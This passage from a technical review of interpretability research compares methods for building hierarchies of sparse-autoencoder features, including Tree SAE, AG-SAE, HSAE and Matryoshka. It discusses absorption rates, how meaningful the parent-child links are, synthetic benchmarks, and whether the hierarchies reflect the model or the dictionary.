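Cao and colleagues show that coverage can mislead. One feature in their dictionary for GPT-2 small was active on 20 per cent of tokens and had no recognisable meaning, yet it had perfect coverage of most of the narrower features they could interpret. Another feature was mainly active on expressions of time such as "today" and "morning". Judged by coverage, it had three children. Two made sense, but the third was for political words such as "Republican" and occurred only where the time feature was weakly active.

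They therefore add a second condition, that the decoder vectors of both parent and child align with the direction of a probe trained to detect when the child is active. More pairs met both conditions in Tree SAE than in the other designs they tested, partly because they designed its training objective to encourage this alignment. They acknowledge that some of Tree SAE's pairs still fail and that many of its features are never active.

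In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) allow a feature to have no parent, one parent or several. Their method, AG-SAE, alternates between choosing sets of parents and retraining the dictionary. On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, they compared it with other designs, including HSAE, which gives each feature at most one parent. For features with a single parent, a language model judged whether the link between the two made sense, without knowing which method had produced it.

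| Dictionary | Absorption (%) | Links judged meaningful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, links added afterwards | 51.4 | 69.1 |
| Matryoshka, best-matching tree | 12.7 | 24.3 |
| HSAE | 10.2 | 56.9 |
| Tree SAE | 5.1 | 23.3 |
| AG-SAE | 9.2 | 76.9 |

Low absorption does not guarantee a meaningful tree. Tree SAE has the lowest absorption but the fewest meaningful links, while the standard dictionary has by far the most absorption and ranks second in number of meaningful links. Shen and colleagues searched for the standard dictionary's links in the same space of possible parent sets as AG-SAE's, which may have helped it. Tree SAE does best by Cao and colleagues' criteria and worst by Shen and colleagues', so the ranking depends heavily on what counts as a link.

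In AG-SAE's final graph, 65 per cent of features have neither parents nor children. Of the features that have a parent, 24 per cent have more than one. For example, a feature for references to appellants in lawsuits has three parents: language about appeals, forms of the word "appeal", and parties to litigation. The child is active in 484 places, and all three parents are active in 442 of them. The three parents are active together in only six other places, so the child is close to a plain combination of its parents, much as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square". Shen and colleagues still count it as a separate feature because including it reduces the reconstruction error by an amount equal to about 6 per cent of the error with no features.

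### Does the tree belong to the model or the dictionary?

The experiments on first letters are the best evidence that some of the structure is in the model. In the simulation, absorption appeared when the narrow feature always or nearly always occurred with the broad one, but not when the features were independent. A gap in a broad feature can therefore be a sign that the hidden states contain nested or nearly nested features. The intervention on "short" also showed that the model used a direction that "short" shares with other words beginning with "s". The model had to learn to store the first letter of many words in a common direction, which doesn't follow from their spelling alone.

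Leask and colleagues broke down a large dictionary into features that closely resembled those of a separate, small dictionary trained directly on hidden states. This suggests that at least some broad features are stable across dictionary sizes, though it is weaker evidence about the links between them.

A dictionary's size and sparsity determine which features split, merge or develop gaps. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that even Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. Hierarchies built from the features also tend to be shallow. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) built graphs from several kinds of dictionary for two image models and Gemma 4 E2B. Most features were directly below an artificial root, and only two methods produced any features at a depth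 of three or more.

Synthetic data can show whether a method finds a hierarchy that is known to exist, but the results conflict. On a small artificial tree with 20 features, Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the true directions almost exactly, while a standard one mixed parent and child features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides much larger data with nested, correlated and overlapping features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used this benchmark to measure the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest matches in the dictionary. With 20 active features, TopK scored 0.64 and Matryoshka 0.31; with 100, the scores were 0.83 and 0.38. The settings came from an earlier experiment, so tuning might narrow the gap, but success on a small tree does not guarantee success on the larger benchmark.

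Shen and colleagues' artificial data had 24 features, eight with no parent, eight with one and eight with two. Tree SAE and HSAE each identified the correct parent for only two of the eight features with one parent, and the correct pair for none of the eight features with two. AG-SAE identified every parent, but the data followed the rule that AG-SAE is designed to detect, that a child is active only when all its parents are.

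Better reconstruction isn't evidence that an autoencoder has learned the correct hierarchy. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) presents an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, which selects each feature to explain what the previous ones did not. On *SynthSAEBench*, this type of autoencoder reconstructed the data better without learning the true features, by exploiting the noise from overlapping features. In Cao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, it had the best reconstruction but more splitting and absorption than TopK.

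In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes with randomized weights. In many settings, interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar to those for trained models. The researchers did not look for hierarchies, but their result means that sensible labels on a parent feature and its child are weak evidence that the model learned the link between them.

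A network with random weights would be a useful null model for feature trees. In an untrained network, the embeddings of "snake" and "short" are independent random vectors, so no direction for "begins with s" should carry over to new words. But the network still distinguishes tokens and some of their contexts, so a dictionary could contain one feature for "snake" and a narrower one for "snake" after "the". These would count as parent and child under a coverage measure, because the first is active wherever the second is. Training dictionaries of several sizes and sparsity levels on both the trained and untrained networks would show which parent-child links recur only in the trained one.
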